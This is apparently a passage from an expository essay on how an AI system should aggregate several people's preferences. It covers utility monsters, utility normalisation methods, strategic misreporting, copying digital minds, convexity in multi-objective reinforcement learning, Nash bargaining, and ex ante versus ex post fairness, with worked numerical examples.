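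If everyone starts with 10 units, each of the nine has a utility of 3.16 and the tenth has 50. Taking one unit from one of the nine lowers that person's utility by 0.16 and raises the tenth's by 5, so the machine takes it. It keeps taking units until each of the nine would gain utility from a little more at the same rate as the tenth, which is 5 per unit. One of the nine with *x* units gains utility at a rate of 1/(2√*x*) per unit, which reaches 5 only when *x* is 0.01. The nine therefore end up with 0.01 units each and the tenth with 99.91. The total utility is 500.45, compared with 78.46 for an equal split.

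Pareto efficiency permits this outcome, as it permits every division that uses all 100 units. The sum requires it.

The result depends on the tenth party's gains not shrinking as its share grows. If its utility were five times the square root of its share, it would still gain five times as much as anyone else from the same amount, but maximizing the sum would give it 73.5 units and leave the others 2.94 each. This is the strongest part of Parfit's reply, because human beings get enough of most things. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, doubt that the same would be true of conscious software. Such a mind could use more hardware to run faster and fit more years of experience into each calendar year. They expect the gains to be nearly proportional to the cost at first and to shrink only as speeds approach the limits of the technology.

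The tenth party does not have to be happy, either. If we subtract 500 from its utility, it goes from −500 with no units to 0 with all of them, and the machine makes the same choice. The party could now be someone in agony, and the units could be doses of a painkiller. *Negative Utility Monsters* uses a similar variation to question Nozick's objection, since many people may want to help a monster that starts out in massive suffering. A designer who finds the first outcome monstrous and the second compassionate is relying on information about how badly off each party is, which a sum of utilities does not use.

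### Whether a monster is a "type error"

Some AI alignment researchers reply that the idea of a utility monster is a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data. The tenth party's preferences alone cannot make it a monster, because they do not fix the unit of its utility. If we divide all its utility numbers by 100, they still represent the same preferences, but maximizing the sum then gives it nothing.

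This reply does not answer Nozick if utility means happiness, because it makes sense to say that a man under torture is less happy than a man watching television. The reply is correct for the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, but the designer still has to choose a scale, and the monster may then come back. The table shows what the machine does with different weights on the tenth party's original utility when the other nine each have a weight of one.

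| Weight on the tenth party | Each of the nine gets | The tenth gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 or less | 11.11 | 0 |
| 0.0316 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 91 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 99.91 |

All these divisions are efficient, and the theorem permits any positive weight. The outcome is very sensitive to that weight. At a weight of 0.0316 everyone gets the same amount, but a designer who sets it about three times too high gives the tenth party 91 units. Calling the monster a type error moves the problem from the utilities to the weights, and the designer still needs a principle for choosing the weights.

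### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

The simplest principle, range normalisation, gives each party's worst available outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, whatever numbers they started with. In the example, the worst outcome is getting nothing and the best is getting all 100 units. Each of the nine then gets a utility of √*x*/10 from *x* units, and the tenth gets *x*/100.

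The machine now gives the tenth party nothing and the other nine 11.11 units each. At this allocation, a small increase is worth 0.015 per unit to each of the nine, but only 0.01 per unit to the tenth. The new scale is equivalent to a weight of 0.02 in the table.

Economists call the rule that maximises the sum of these rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's premises. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another using gambles between that person's best and worst outcomes. One of the nine finds 25 units for certain as good as an even chance of all 100, because √25 is half of √100, so their preference for 25 units over nothing has a strength of 0.5. The tenth party finds 25 units only as good as a one-quarter chance of all 100, so its preference has a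 strength of 0.25.

Their additional axiom, impartiality, applies when two people disagree about a pair of gambles and everyone else is indifferent. If the two people's preferences are equally strong, the machine must be indifferent as well. The proof is short:

1. Harsanyi's theorem, in its strong Pareto version, gives every person a positive weight.
2. For any two people there is a pair of gambles between which everyone else is indifferent, and on which one of the two gains exactly as much as the other loses on the scale from 0 to 1. To construct it, Karni and Weymark assume that for each person there are two gambles that matter only to that person. They mix one person's pair with the other's and dilute the stronger preference until the two match.
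3. By impartiality the machine is indifferent, so the first person's weight times the gain equals the second person's weight times the loss. Since the gain and the loss are the same size, the weights are equal.

The mathematics does not justify the scale itself. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using it to compare people is a moral judgement, which treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. They offer several defences, for example that probabilities are a natural measure of intensity, but concede that all are contentious.

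In return, the designer gets a limit on utility monsters. Nobody can gain more than one point from anything, so no single party can outweigh nine others who would each fall from near their best outcome to near their worst. But the rule can still give everything to one party. Suppose all ten parties love risk, and each has a rescaled utility of (*x*/100)². An equal split then has a total of 0.1, while giving everything to one party has a total of 1, so the rule requires the machine to leave nine parties with nothing. The total is the same whichever party receives everything, and each party would prefer a fair lottery for all 100 units to a certain 10.

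### What equal ranges cost

Range normalisation gives everyone's range of utilities the same weight, so trivial interests can count as much as vital ones. Suppose a robot has only two options, to fetch the medicine that will save Alice's life or to paint the hall in Bob's favourite colour. Alice and Bob each have one outcome worth 1 and one worth 0, so the robot is indifferent. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, trace objections of this kind to the 1950s, when Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of small gambles over a dollar for a rich person and a poor one. If the tenth party's units are painkillers, that party suffers under range normalisation while the other nine divide the supply.

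A designer could measure each range over everything that might happen in a person's life, so that the colour of the hall takes up only a small part of Bob's. This would help Alice, but the machine's decisions would then depend on how people feel about utopias and catastrophes that are not among its options and that nobody has described precisely.

If the designer measures the range only over the available options, the outcome can depend on options that nobody takes. Fleurbaey and Zuber attribute this criticism to Arrow. In the ten-party example, suppose a new regulation forbids giving anyone more than 25 units. The old choice of 11.11 units for each of the nine and none for the tenth is still allowed, but everyone's best outcome is now 25 units, so the nine have utility √*x*/5 and the tenth has *x*/25. The machine now gives the tenth party 25 units and the others 8.33 each. Anyone who can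 add or remove options can therefore influence the result without changing the weights.

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a different scale, on which an additional unit is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. People who dislike risk then have a stronger claim on resources below the line and a weaker one above it. Suppose the line is at 4 units. Each of the nine gains 0.25 per additional unit there, so the machine scales the tenth party's 5 per unit down to 0.25, using the weight of 0.05 in the table. The nine then get 4 units each and the tenth gets 64. The poverty line sets a minimum for the nine, which neither the original numbers nor Pareto efficiency did.

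The floor only holds if there is enough for everybody. A floor of 12 units for each of the ten parties would require 120 units, but there are only 100. The machine then gives the nine 11.11 units each and the tenth nothing, because the nine dislike risk and the tenth does not. The designer must also decide where to set the floor, and a floor of 1 unit would give the tenth party 91. That decision requires a judgement about need, which is probably the right thing to argue about, but no theorem about consistency will settle it.

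### Equal spread instead of equal range

Variance normalisation uses the utilities of all the options rather than only the best and the worst. It rescales each party's utilities so that their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is 1. The essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, compares this method with range normalisation and several others. It is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Something like a utility monster can appear in that case too. A theory that doubles the value of an outcome with every additional person will dominate an unscaled sum even if the person considers the theory incredibly unlikely.

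Variance is defined only when each option has a probability. If every way of dividing the 100 units is equally likely, variance normalisation gives the tenth party a weight of about 0.031, and the machine gives that party 5.5 units and the others 10.5 each. Of the methods so far, this comes closest to an equal split without anyone choosing a poverty line.

The result is sensitive to which outcomes the machine uses to calculate the variances, though. Suppose it instead uses a list of ten sample outcomes, in each of which a different party gets everything. The tenth party's weight is then 0.02 and it gets nothing. Now suppose someone lists each of the nine outcomes that favour the other parties ten times, once for each colour of gift wrap. The colour doesn't matter, but outcomes in which the tenth party gets everything now make up a smaller share of the list, so its utilities vary less and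 the method scales them up. Its weight rises to 0.06 and it gets 75 units.

The essay gives this sensitivity to duplicates as one reason to doubt variance normalisation. Another is that its answer can change when it distinguishes situations by details nobody cares about, such as a proposal's ink colour. Range normalisation has neither problem, because duplicates do not change anyone's best or worst outcome. The essay's author still finds it strange that the worst outcome should matter so much, but concludes that this crude method has the best formal properties of those compared.

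### Misreporting

The discussion so far assumes that the machine has accurate information about what everyone wants. If it has to ask them, they may lie. Without normalisation, anyone can gain influence by multiplying all their reported utilities by a thousand. Range normalisation makes this lie useless, but people can still exaggerate some preferences relative to others.

The tenth party gets nothing if it is honest. Suppose it claims instead that 55 units would satisfy it completely and that anything less would be worthless. If the machine treats this as true, giving the party 55 units yields a full point of utility. The other nine are left with 5 units each, and their combined utility drops from 3 to 2.01. The total still rises from 3 to 3.01, so the liar gets the 55 units.

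The tenth party cannot push this much further. If it claimed to need 56 units, the claim would fail because the other nine would lose more than a point in total. As long as the others are honest, the tenth party cannot get more than about 55.6 units, whatever it reports. With 99 other parties of the same kind instead of nine, the limit would be about 19. A designer should want this sort of guarantee because it holds even if one party is dishonest. But it weakens if several parties lie, and there is no limit at all with only one other party.

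According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalisation resists lying in certain circumstances when a party does not know what the others want. An exaggerated report usually has a higher variance, so the method scales it down. A party that does know what the others want can gain a great deal by lying. Suppose again that all divisions are equally likely, and the tenth party claims to care only about getting at least 99 units. This has a one in a billion billion chance of happening, so the reported utility is almost always 0 and its variance is tiny. To bring the variance up to 1, the machine multiplies the report by about a billion. The tenth party's gain from 99 units is then about 50 million times as large as the combined loss to the other nine, so the machine gives it the 99 units. It would do the same for a party that sincerely wanted only this,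 so variance normalisation can create a utility monster from preferences that would not produce one under range normalisation.

The essay notes that no method of this kind is immune to lying unless one party dictates the result. A designer can therefore only choose which lies will work, and might reasonably prefer a method that limits the damage a single liar can do.

### Monsters by number

The limit on a single party protects less if one party can become many. Parfit pointed out that a utility monster could be a vast population of lives barely worth living, which a sum of welfare ranks above a smaller, happy one. He thought this case was harder to dismiss than Nozick's because we can easily imagine such a life, and we can imagine that there are very many of them. Only a lack of resources prevents such a population from existing.

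Suppose 991 newcomers replace the tenth party, each with the same square-root utility as the original nine, so none is greedy or unusually good at turning resources into well-being. Range normalisation, variance normalisation and the plain sum all give each party 0.1 units. The original nine, who each had at least 11 units under range normalisation, now have 0.9 units between them.

Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could make such cases real. They avoid the word "monster", which they find potentially offensive, and speak of super-beneficiaries, beings that derive well-being from resources with superhuman efficiency. Software is easy to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Digital minds might also need little energy. In one hypothetical comparison, the energy that sustains a human for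 a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse efficiency with number. That digital minds outnumber humans is no evidence that any of them gets more well-being from a unit than a human does. This is a fair criticism of their definition, but it makes little difference to the original nine, who lose almost everything to newcomers no more efficient than they are.

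Copying is most dangerous when the copies all want the same thing. Suppose the tenth party is a digital mind that wants resources for a project, and all its copies want them for the same project. If the machine uses range normalisation and counts each copy as a party, the project's weight grows with every copy.

| Copies, including the original | Each of the nine gets | The project gets |
|---|---|---|
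| 1 | 11.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 75 |
| 5 | 1 | 91 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 99.91 |

Fifty copies exactly cancel the effect of the normalisation and bring back the original monster. Karni and Weymark's argument assumes that for each person there are two gambles that matter only to that person. Perfect copies with identical preferences violate this assumption, so the argument does not require the machine to count them all. But this protection is weak, because if each copy also cares a little about its own battery, the assumption can hold again and every copy gets a full weight.

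Preferences that take few resources to satisfy are another route. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone could design a mind whose only wish is that a certain red button be pressed at least once. Suppose a thousand minds each have only one wish, which takes 0.1 units to grant. Range normalisation gives a full point for each wish granted. The machine therefore uses all 100 units on the thousand wishes and leaves the original nine with nothing, because even the last 0.1 units would be worth less than a tenth of a point to them.

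A designer might reply that minds this simple should not count. Shulman and Bostrom make a related complaint that normalisation may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. Excluding the thermostat requires a view about which systems have interests and how strong those interests are, which is the kind of comparison between minds that normalisation was supposed to avoid. The reply on the Effective Altruism Forum is more sympathetic to equal scales. Its author suspects that all minds capable of conscious pleasure and pain have equally intense maximum experiences. A commenter answers that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times, in which case no single scale could equate both their worst pains and their greatest pleasures. The author accepts that this probably defeats the simple version of the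 proposal.

A machine could also divide one vote among all copies of the same original, so that copying gains nothing and the fifty copies can't take over. But Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If the copies are separate people, each would have only a fiftieth of a vote through no fault of its own. They also consider setting the weights by bargaining, so that super-beneficiaries get no more than their power allows, but worry that this comes close to "might makes right" and gives no help to anyone who cares about the weak.

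The conflict might be mild if resources were abundant. The forum reply quotes Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that, in a world with very many digital minds, 0.01% of all resources might be 90% as good for humans as having everything. That would require the benefit to humans of extra resources to level off far more sharply than in the example, where 0.01% of the resources gives someone only 1% of the utility of having them all. According to the reply, Bostrom has elsewhere doubted that it would level off, since a richer world might invent new ways for people to live well that need a lot of resources.

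## Dividing a resource: balanced outcomes that a weighted sum does not single out

With the right weight on the tenth party, a weighted sum divided the 100 units fairly evenly, because the nine others each wanted a second unit less than a first. But if Alice and Bob divide 100 units and their utilities are proportional to their shares, no weights single out an even split. Unequal weights give one person everything. Equal weights leave all full divisions tied, so the designer gets an even split only if the machine happens to break the tie that way.

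On a plot with Alice's score on one axis and Bob's on the other, a weighted sum acts like a ruler whose slope depends on the weights. When the ruler slides outwards until it is about to leave the Pareto front, any point it still touches has the largest weighted total. Here the front is a straight line, so the ruler last touches either one end or the whole line.

### A front with a dent

Suppose a robot has only three policies, which give Alice and Bob scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses the pairs (10, 0) and (4, 4) to show that equal weights can favour a policy that ignores one user. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is 1 − *w*, the three weighted sums are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never has the highest sum, whatever the weights. Yet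 it is Pareto efficient among the three, since switching to either of the others lowers one person's score by four points. If the third policy had scored (6, 6), any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it.

A set of score combinations is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The three policies do not form a convex set. The point (4, 4) lies in a dent below the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so no choice of positive weights gives it the highest total. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows the same effect in small simulated worlds, where weighted sums with eleven different settings of the weights missed solutions in the dented parts of the front. An algorithm that keeps a set of undominated options, rather than computing a single total, found most of those solutions.

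### What a coin toss does

The robot can fill the dent by randomising. If it tosses a fair coin between the first two policies, each owner has an expected score of 5, so both would prefer the toss to a certain 4, and (4, 4) is no longer efficient. By varying the odds, the robot can reach every point on the line between (10, 0) and (0, 10) in expectation. But each toss still gives one owner 10 and the other nothing. Equal weights also do not single out a fair coin, because every choice of odds has the same expected total.

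Lu, Herman and Yu prove a general version of this result in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (ICLR 2023). They study tasks that go on indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less, and stationary policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present situation. They show that the expected scores of these policies form a convex set. Many researchers had believed that the set was irregular in shape, so that weighted sums would miss many efficient policies.

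We can record how often a policy takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up the results gives the policy's expected scores. For any two stationary policies, there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs, so its scores lie halfway between. The set of achievable scores is therefore convex, so every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum, though some weights may be zero.

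Weights are still a poor way to find a balanced policy. Lu and colleagues point out that the front consists of flat faces that meet at corners, and that almost all weights lead to a corner. Weights can reach the middle of a face only if they match its slope exactly, and then every point on that face ties. They therefore add a bonus for randomness to the reward. Suppose the robot can only feed Alice or feed Bob, for 10 points each. With equal weights and the bonus, choosing by a fair coin flip becomes the single best policy. With a weight of 0.6 on Alice and a bonus of strength 1, the robot feeds her 88% of the time, instead of always. In tests on simulated walking robots, the method learned more stably than earlier ones based on weighted sums, though too large a bonus lowered the final performance. However, the bonus rewards unpredictability, which coincides with fairness only when the weights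 are equal.

How unfair a random policy is also depends on how often the robot tosses the coin. If there is only one meal, one owner goes hungry. If the robot tosses again on each of 100 afternoons, each owner will very probably win between 40 and 60 times. A robot with a memory can divide the meals more evenly by alternating between the owners. Similarly, Fan and colleagues describe an assistant that buys dessert for a household and should consider who got their favourite in previous weeks. A stationary policy can do this only if its description of the present situation includes the past.

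The convexity theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy for given weights. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, accept the result for problems small enough to store a separate entry for every situation. But a neural network learns through many small adjustments, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change raises the weighted total although a large one would. In their two-objective illustration, training on a weighted sum stopped short of the efficient set from some starting points. Their own method, which chooses each adjustment so that no objective should fall, reached it every time. They report that avoiding local optima matters most for two-legged and humanoid robots, which otherwise tend to settle into habits such as frequent falling. So if a trained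 system neglects an objective, the weights on its objectives may not be the cause, and changing them may not help.

### Four rules that look for balance

A designer can also replace the sum. In the table, *u*ᵢ is a person's utility, *d*ᵢ is their utility without an agreement, and *M*ᵢ is the highest utility they could get without anyone else falling below their own no-agreement level.

| Rule | What it maximises |
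|---|---|
| Nash product | (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The smallest of the fractions (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)/(*M*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) |
| Maximin | The smallest *u*ᵢ |
| Soft maximin (one version) | −(e^(−*ku*₁) + e^(−*ku*₂) + … + e^(−*ku*ₙ)), with *k* above zero |

The Nash product, Kalai-Smorodinsky, maximin and soft maximin all give Alice and Bob 50 units each if having no agreement is worth 0 to both. If the robot must pick one of the three policies without flipping a coin, their Nash products are 0, 0 and 16, so maximizing the product selects (4, 4). Kalai-Smorodinsky and maximin select the same policy, but soft maximin does so only if *k* is above about 0.08. The exponential in soft maximin makes low scores count more heavily as *k* increases, so a very large *k* gives nearly the same choices as maximin, and a very small *k* gives nearly the same choices as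 the sum.

The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on training language models, lists the four properties that characterise it:

- Symmetry: people in interchangeable positions get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero of someone's utility changes nothing.
- Pareto efficiency: the solution leaves no available Pareto improvement.
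- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that would not have won leaves the winner in place.

The uniqueness proof works only for some sets of options. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers usually assume the set is closed and convex, so that there is exactly one solution. If the parties can't use a coin toss to choose between options, the set may not be convex, and several options can tie. For example, (8, 2), (2, 8) and (4, 4) all have a product of 16.

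The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also scale-invariant, because it first rescales each person's gains to run from their no-agreement level to their best. Range normalisation does much the same before adding up the scores. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) explains that the two differ because maximising the sum lowers one person's gain whenever doing so raises someone else's by more. Kalai-Smorodinsky does not make such trades, since it maximises the smallest share of their possible gain that anyone receives.

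Fan and colleagues place the sum, the Nash product and maximin in one family. They raise each utility to a power *p*, average the results, and take the *p*-th root. This gives the ordinary average when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean (the *n*-th root of the product of *n* utilities) as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity. For any *p* below 1, moving some utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the result if the transfer is smaller than the gap between them, whereas the ordinary average stays the same.

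### The ten parties again

The utility monster example had 100 units to divide among ten parties. Nine had utility equal to the square root of their share, and the tenth had utility equal to five times its share. If everyone's utility is 0 without an agreement, the rules divide the units as follows.

| Rule | Each of the nine gets | The tenth gets | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 0.01 | 99.91 | 500.5 |
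| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.97 | 28.24 | 166.6 |
| Nash product | 9.09 | 18.18 | 118.0 |
| Soft maximin (*k* = 1) | 10.96 | 1.36 | 36.6 |
| Maximin | 11.04 | 0.66 | 33.2 |

The tenth party's factor of five does not affect which division maximizes the Nash product, because any such factor multiplies the product for every division by the same amount. The best division depends on the percentage by which each party's utility grows. Adding 1% to an ordinary party's share raises its utility by about 0.5%, while adding 1% to the tenth party's share raises its utility by 1%. The product is therefore largest when the tenth party gets twice as much as each of the others. Maximin instead gives units to whichever party is worst off until all ten have the same utility, about 3.32, which the tenth party reaches with only 0.66 units.

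All five divisions are Pareto efficient, and in this example a weighted sum could reproduce each of them. If the other nine parties have a weight of one, the tenth would need a weight of 0.0301 for the maximin division, 0.0332 for the Nash product and 0.0354 for Kalai-Smorodinsky. A designer would have to know these weights to three or four decimal places and change them whenever the tenth party reported its utility in new units, whereas the Nash product adjusts for new units automatically.

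The Nash product is also more stable when the options change. Under the regulation that caps each share at 25 units, range normalisation raises the tenth party's share from nothing to 25. The Nash product's division stays the same, because it already gave nobody more than 25 units. Kalai-Smorodinsky cuts the tenth party's share from 28.24 units to 15.34, further than the cap requires, because the cap also changes everyone's best possible outcome.

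### What balance costs

If the utilities are comparable, the Nash product gives up more than three quarters of the total that the sum achieves. If they are not, the totals in the table are meaningless. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, shows that this loss can be real with an example in which 100 tokens are worth a cent each to Alice and ten million dollars each to Bob. The Nash product and Kalai-Smorodinsky both give them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets 500 million dollars. The essay's author would rather give Bob all the tokens and have him pay Alice half of the billion dollars. Bob then does as well as before, and Alice gets 500 million dollars instead of 50 cents. A commenter objects that this places no value on Bob's ability to turn tokens into money. The author replies that Bob has this ability by luck, and that if he had paid for it,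 he should recover his costs before they split the rest. A designer should check whether the parties can pay each other before accepting an even division of the resource.

Maximin can also give one party most of the resource. Suppose the tenth party's utility is only 0.01 times its share. Maximin then gives it 92.3 units and leaves the others 0.85 each. A party can therefore get more under maximin by understating how much each unit helps it, whereas under the sum it gets more by exaggerating. The Nash product resists both lies because neither changes the percentage by which utility grows.

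However, the Nash product depends on what people would have without an agreement. If the tenth party could seize 50 units and leave the others with nothing, its no-agreement utility would be 250, and maximizing the Nash product would give it 59.1 units and the other nine 4.5 each. A stronger party can therefore gain from its threats, unless the designer bases the no-agreement utilities on what people are entitled to instead of what they could take. A party can also gain by copying itself. Fifty copies of the tenth party that all want the same project would contribute fifty factors to the product, and the project would get 91.7 units.

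### Before and after the coin lands

If coin tosses are allowed, a designer who chooses the Nash product must also decide whether the robot multiplies expected scores or the scores people end up with. The fair coin gives Alice and Bob expected scores of 5 each, for a product of 25, which beats the 16 of the (4, 4) policy. But after any toss one of them has a score of 0, so if the robot multiplies final scores, the product is always 0 and (4, 4) wins.

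The first method applies fairness to the chances people have before the coin lands (ex ante), and the second applies it to what they end up with (ex post). A robot that uses the second method chooses (4, 4) although both owners would prefer the toss, so it violates ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any robot that satisfies expected utility theory but does not maximise a weighted sum must sometimes violate ex ante Pareto.

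Some machine learning researchers choose the ex ante view. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a fairness formula that gives more weight to lower expected scores. It shows that random policies do at least as well as deterministic ones by this standard, and sometimes better. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if the rule always rewards an improvement in any expected score, the robot needs to randomise among at most *K* efficient deterministic policies, where *K* is the number of objectives (two for Alice and Bob).

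Fan and colleagues take the ex post view, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs. This makes the robot's problem much harder than the ex ante version, for which an efficient algorithm exists. They prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best policy for the expected geometric mean. This holds even when no chance is involved, because a robot handing out indivisible items one by one already faces the same difficulty.

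*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) makes the philosophical case for breaking ex ante Pareto. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 to each. The second leaves one child with perfect sight, worth 1, and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. The second medicine gives each child a higher expected utility, 0.825.

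Teresa cares about equality. If she knew that the second medicine would cure Adam, she would choose the first for Bill's sake, and if she knew that it would cure Bill, she would choose the first for Adam's sake. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore think it would be irrational to choose the second merely because she doesn't know which child it will cure. They think the children share an interest in the gamble only because nobody knows how it will turn out.

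The argument assumes that Teresa would rightly choose equality under certainty, which a utilitarian would deny. It also doesn't apply when only one person is at risk, because Teresa's choice would then depend on what she learned. And if a fair chance is valuable in itself, the child who did badly under the second medicine would have the consolation that they could have done well, which might be enough to make that medicine the better choice.

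Their argument doesn't always support the Nash product. If blindness has a utility of 0, the first medicine has a product of 0.64 and the second has a product of 0.65 however the gamble turns out, so the second has the higher product. If blindness has a utility above 0.2, the first has the higher product. Anyone who uses the Nash product to protect the worst-off person therefore needs to choose the zero point of the utility scale carefully.

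Robots are often in a different position from Teresa's. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that someone both parties have engaged to promote their expected interests may have good reason to do what both prefer. A household robot is arguably such an agent, which makes it harder to justify overruling Alice and Bob. A system that allocates public resources has a stronger reason to overrule such preferences. The paper's real-world example is the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision not to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that the expected harms of screening modestly exceeded the expected benefits for each woman, although screening would have considerably helped those with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that the officials had a duty to consider how the results would be distributed, as well as a duty to each woman.

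Even those who accept unequal treatment of gambles should not use the raw product. Suppose the robot can give Alice and Bob 6 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives both 10 or both 0. Both prefer the certain 6, and they receive equal amounts either way. But the expected product is 36 for the certain option and 50 for the toss, so the robot chooses the toss. The geometric mean avoids this because its expected value is 6 for the certain option and 5 for the toss. It still ranks (4, 4) above the one-sided coin toss.

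Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, builds a general rule on this idea. For each possible outcome, he finds the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome. The best gamble is the one for which this level is highest on average. The rule follows people's shared preferences when a risk cannot make them unequal. He contrasts it with the ex ante view, under which a change in climate could count as harmless because every region has a chance of gaining, even if the world is certain to end up with a much worse distribution. The drawback is that his rule often cannot evaluate one group in isolation, so a decision about the living may depend on how well off the dead were.

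### Which rule people endorse

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the proposal with the larger sum of benefits or the larger Nash product. They asked adults in the United States to imagine a health department considering three proposals, each with a stated benefit for three equally large groups, and to choose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits. In one scenario, one proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has by far the larger product.

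Each of four conditions had 102 participants, who saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, boxes whose volume represented the product, both, or neither. When the rules disagreed, 54% to 76% of answers followed the Nash product, depending on the condition, and 11% to 18% followed the sum. Random guessing would give 33%. Participants also preferred the product's choice to maximin's, and to that of a sum with an inequality penalty wherever the two differed.

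Support for the product was weakest without charts. When both rules recommended the same proposal, as few as 42% of answers in one condition matched it, so many participants probably found the bare numbers hard to use. But the charts do not seem to have created the preference, since people favoured the product even when they saw only the chart designed for the sum.

It is less clear that the participants rejected adding up utilities, because the experiment treated dollars, minutes and years as if they were utilities. Someone who thinks the first 50 dollars matter more than the next 50 could choose the even proposal and still be a utilitarian, since maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. The outcomes were also certain, so the experiment did not test whether people would keep (4, 4) if everyone affected preferred a coin toss.

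How often the choice of rule matters depends on the scenarios. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules disagreed in about 17% of scenarios with random benefits between 1 and 101, 15% of those in a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, and only 0.7% of those in a dataset about accidents involving self-driving cars.

They also gave the scenarios to GPT-4, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. When the rules disagreed, it favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the scenarios limited to benefits of 1, 51 and 101, it did no better than chance at finding the proposal on which both rules agreed, except when the prompt explained only the product and not both calculations. With random benefits, it beat chance in every condition. So a designer who asked this model to judge compromises would have got answers that looked human in some cases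 but not in others.

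## A cake-dividing robot whose owners hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a machine whose owners disagree about them. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see a cake. It can give the whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or cut it in half. To each of them, no cake is worth 0, half a cake 20 and a whole cake 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other believes, but neither has changed their mind.

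The owners choose the robot's policy before it sees the cake. The table gives each owner's expected utility for six policies, calculated from that owner's own beliefs.

| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
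| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

The second policy is a bet on the colour. Alice and Bob each think they have a 90% chance of winning a cake worth 30, so each expects 27. Both prefer the bet to an even split, so the even split is inefficient. Pareto efficiency only permitted lopsided outcomes in the earlier examples, but here it requires them. The last five policies in the table are efficient, and any other efficient policy is a lottery between two of them. All of these policies give one person the whole cake for at least one colour.

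Alice and Bob must disagree enough for both to prefer the bet. If each were only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and they would rather have half a cake.

### Weights before and after the robot looks

Suppose the robot maximises a weighted sum only after seeing the cake, with a weight of *r* on Alice and 1 − *r* on Bob. Whatever the cake's colour, giving Alice everything scores 30*r*, an even split scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*). The robot therefore gives Alice the cake if *r* is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if *r* is below one third, and cuts it in half in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but no value of *r* makes "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" both optimal. So no fixed weighting can reproduce the bet, and Critch and Russell show that every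 such weighting leaves at least one owner expecting less than 27.

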